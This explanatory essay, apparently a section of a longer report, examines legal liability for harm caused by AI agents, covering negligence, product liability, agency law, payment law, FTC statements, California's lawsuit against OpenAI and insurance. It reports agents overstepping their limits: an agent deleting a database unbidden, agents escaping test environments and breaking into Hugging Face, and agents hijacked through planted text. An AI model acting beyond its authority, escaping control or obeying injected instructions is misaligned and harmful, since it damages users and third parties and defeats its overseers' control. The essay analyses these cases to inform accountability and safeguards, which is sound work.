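A draft American bill comes closer to a law for everyday agents. *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, describes rules for agents that shop, bank, book travel or manage accounts on large online platforms. Providers would have to register these agents with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency. Platforms would have to admit registered agents on fair terms, which would weaken the veto that Amazon won in court. An agent could not foreseeably harm its user or go against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep records of its actions for the user. Users could not waive these duties, even if they wanted an agent that took more risks.

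All of those duties protect the user. The bill would also direct the FTC to develop proposals to prevent harm to businesses and the government when agents are involved in fraud, misuse or a "genuine mistake". The friend with the leaked passport is neither a business nor the government, so he would still depend on general law.

### Three legal arguments about one lost manuscript

Suppose a freelancer keeps a manuscript in an old file format in a folder she shares with a client. The client's agent tidies the folder and destroys the file, which would cost her $10,000 to replace. Across a million users' folders, the same fault destroys the work of 100 freelancers, and the developer knew about the fault from tests. Laws differ between countries and American states, so the freelancer can't be sure of winning a lawsuit, but she has at least three arguments.

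Her first is negligence. She has to prove that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her loss. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that someone is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented:

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. The developer's expected harm is 1 million dollars (100 × 10,000). If it could have spent 50,000 dollars to make the agent skip old files, it was careless not to. The client had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying such a file, so his expected harm was 1 dollar. A five-minute backup might not have been worth making, unless it also protected him against other mistakes.

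Courts rarely do this arithmetic, but the formula shows how negligence law can set a risk threshold that nobody has written down. It also leaves the remaining risk with the victim. If the fix had cost 2 million dollars, leaving it out would not have been careless, and the freelancer would have to bear the loss herself. The threshold can also change over time. CPI reports that what passes for reasonable care today may look negligent once industry standards are firmly established. If most cloud providers adopt a 48-hour delay on deletions like Railway's, those without one will find it harder to argue that they were careful. Many American courts are also reluctant to award damages for negligence when the loss is purely financial, so the freelancer may have to persuade a judge that a computer file is property.

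Under product liability, she would argue that the agent was defective, perhaps because it lacked a safeguard or a warning. Florida's attorney general has already used this theory against OpenAI over its chatbot. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes this argument easier, because the victim of a defective product doesn't have to prove fault. It treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. According to Hennis, it covers injury, damage to property and the loss of data not used for work. The freelancer's manuscript is work, so the directive would not help her, although somebody who lost family photographs to the same defect could claim.

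The freelancer's last argument comes from the law of human agents. Employers generally have to pay for an employee's careless mistakes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a court treated the client's software like an employee, she could claim from the client without showing that he should have made a backup. CPI expects courts to ask whether the person or company that deployed an agent authorised its conduct. The client would say he had only asked the software to tidy. The freelancer could answer that an assistant who shreds a manuscript while tidying an office is still doing the employer's work, even if they do it badly.

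This argument can also apply to vendors. A court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, an HR software company, on the theory that its screening tool functioned as an agent of the employers who used it.

In California, none of the defendants could argue that the AI itself caused the harm, because a state law called AB 316, in force since January 2026, denies that defense to anyone who developed, modified or used the system. The freelancer would still have to prove her case against a person or company. The legal commentary *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) concludes that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

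### When the agent buys the wrong thing

A user who loses money through her agent will probably turn first to her bank. American law protects her well against payments she didn't authorise, but much less against payments she regrets. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which covers debit cards and bank transfers, generally doesn't count a transfer as unauthorised if she gave the person who made it access to her account, unless she had told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The Truth in Lending Act caps her loss from unauthorised credit card use at 50 dollars, but the cap doesn't cover payments by someone who had her actual, implied or apparent authority. Congress wrote these definitions for people who lend or steal cards, and it isn't obvious how they apply to software that misreads a request.

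The traveller whose agent books a room in Naples, Florida, would probably have to rely on the hotel's goodwill for a refund, because she gave the agent her card to book a room. Her case is stronger if the agent ignored an instruction to ask first, as Operator did when it bought the eggs, and stronger still if a criminal hijacked the agent with planted text. Even then, the bank might reply that the payment came from software she had let into her account. If the hotel refunds her, it bears the loss, although it did nothing wrong and may not have known it was dealing with an agent.

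### Who told the agent to do it?

On 25 September 2026, the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, objected to describing agents as if they had wills of their own. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* quotes him as saying that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" Ferguson added that when companies had described systems as beyond human control, later reviews of the audit trails found that the systems had been carrying out instructions. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026), he concluded that businesses can't abdicate responsibility when an agent goes wrong.

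Ferguson was speaking at a Reuters event, so his remarks have no legal force, and he wasn't asking for new laws. In April, he had told lawmakers that the FTC should use its existing powers and not become an overarching regulator of AI, according to *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (Koenig, 2026). But the agency had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, reportedly over safety controls, consumer data and agents that had operated outside their test environments. It could also act against leading AI developers that break the safety commitments they made at the White House that autumn. Ferguson's predecessor, Lina Khan, called self-regulation by big tech "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

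The comparison with a tool works well when an agent does what somebody asked. It is harder to apply to PocketOS, where an agent with a routine task deleted a database without being told to. Three agencies in Ferguson's own government, NIST, NSA and CISA, recognise such cases. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits, although neither the operator nor an attacker told it to.

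Ferguson's conclusion can hold despite this objection, because responsibility doesn't have to depend on instructions. A shop that leaves a ladder leaning badly, for example, may have to pay if it falls and injures someone. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, argues that calling an agent rogue doesn't explain how it got the power to do harm. In the PocketOS case, both PocketOS and Railway had helped give the agent that power.

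Hennis suggests dividing responsibility according to what each side controls. In his example, a sales team lets an agent merge duplicate customer records, and it merges two that aren't duplicates, so one customer's history disappears. The developer is responsible for any fault in how the agent matches records, and the sales team for letting the agent change records without review. This seems sensible, because each is responsible for the mistake it could have prevented.

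Hacking laws fit harm done by agents less well than consumer law does. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that they are poorly equipped to deal with agents. Unlike negligence law, the main federal hacking statute requires a person to access a computer intentionally, and a developer whose agent unexpectedly breaks into one may not have intended that.

### California's case against OpenAI

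California's suit over the break-in at Hugging Face tests some of these ideas. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, the state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, which is roughly an unreasonable interference with something the public shares. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how strictly it controlled these tests and missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped. By its own account, OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack, days later.

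The break-in was apparently one of many incidents. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That total doesn't give an error rate without the number of tests, but it matters more to outsiders than the rate does. The state complains that OpenAI refused to give details of every incident. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of repeatedly obstructing its investigation.

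OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The company also said it took the problem seriously and would keep working with the attorney general. If its competitors are no safer, that is a reason to regulate all the labs, but a weak defence of OpenAI. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for not carrying working radios, although few tugs had them, reasoning that a whole trade can be slow to adopt an available precaution. That was a negligence case and California is relying on other laws, but the same reasoning applies here.

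California also argues that it is unfair for people and organisations who use connected computers to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. But a victory for the state might not compensate those who have already paid. The Attorney General is asking for civil penalties and a court order, and the penalties would go to the government, not to Hugging Face.

### What liability can't reach

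Liability has two large advantages over a numerical threshold. It makes the company that profits from an agent pay for the harm, and nobody has to agree beforehand on how much harm is too much. If the developer had to pay all 100 freelancers whether or not it had been careless, it would face a bill of 1 million dollars. It would have a reason to make any fix that cost less than that, and it knows better than a regulator which fixes would work. If every fix cost more, it would release the agent as it was, but the freelancers would still be compensated.

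This works only if the victims get paid. If only 1 in 10 freelancers recovers her loss, the developer expects to pay $100,000 for $1 million of harm, so it has no financial reason to spend $200,000 on a fix that would prevent that harm. A court could restore the incentive by multiplying each award by ten, but it would need to know how many victims never sued.

Some people harmed by an agent, such as victims of identity fraud, may never find out that an agent was involved. Jordi Weinstock, who works on AI and law at Harvard, points out in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) that one agent may split a task among thousands of others, so that no human can easily reconstruct who did what. Good records would help, and Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need logs of who authorised each task and what limits applied. But under the draft bill from Senator Warner's office,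 the agent's records would go to its user, who may not want to show them to the person the agent harmed.

Weinstock and two colleagues, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, propose sorting AI systems the way medieval English law sorted dogs and wild animals, by how dangerous they are and whether anyone is responsible for them. A chatbot run by a city is like a small pet dog, whose owner pays for the occasional bite. An AI system that ranks emergency patients is like a dangerous dog, which needs stricter rules but still has an owner. A dangerous agent that nobody controls is like a wolf. Liability can't do much about such agents, because there may be nobody to sue, so the law has to stop people from releasing them.

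Even when victims know who harmed them, suing may not be worth the trouble. If a fault costs 100,000 people $10 each, the total loss is $1 million, but none of them would hire a lawyer to recover their share. They could join in a class action, or a public agency could sue for them. The AI AGENT Act would count each affected user as a separate violation, which would make many small losses expensive for a company. Harmed people who aren't users might still need a claim like the one California brings on behalf of the public.

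A company may also be too poor to pay for the damage its agent does. Suppose a start-up worth 2 million dollars sells an agent with a 1 percent chance each year of causing 100 million dollars of damage. The expected harm is 1 million dollars a year, but the start-up can lose only the 2 million it has, so its expected loss is 20,000 dollars a year. It has no financial reason to spend 50,000 dollars a year on a safeguard that would eliminate the danger.

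Compulsory insurance could correct this, because an insurer that has to cover the full 100 million would charge for the full risk. It could also set its own thresholds, for example by discounting premiums for developers whose agents can undo deletions. Most places require drivers to carry insurance for similar reasons. But insurers can exclude losses caused by AI from ordinary business policies, and they have reason to be wary of agents that share a model.

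If an insurer covers 1,000 companies for $1 million each, and each company has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an agent failure that costs the full amount, the insurer expects to pay $1 million a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of paying more than $5 million in a year is less than 1 in 1,000. If instead the failures all come from one fault in a shared model, the average stays the same, but the insurer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of owing $1 billion. It would then have to keep enormous reserves, cap what it pays for any single fault, or refuse to insure so many users of one model.

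The last limit is that courts act late and can award only money. California sued four months after the break-in, and a judgment could take years. By then, OpenAI will probably have replaced the models involved several times. If an agent deletes a shared folder containing someone's only photographs of a dead parent, a 48-hour chance to undo the deletion is worth more to that person than a strong claim for damages.
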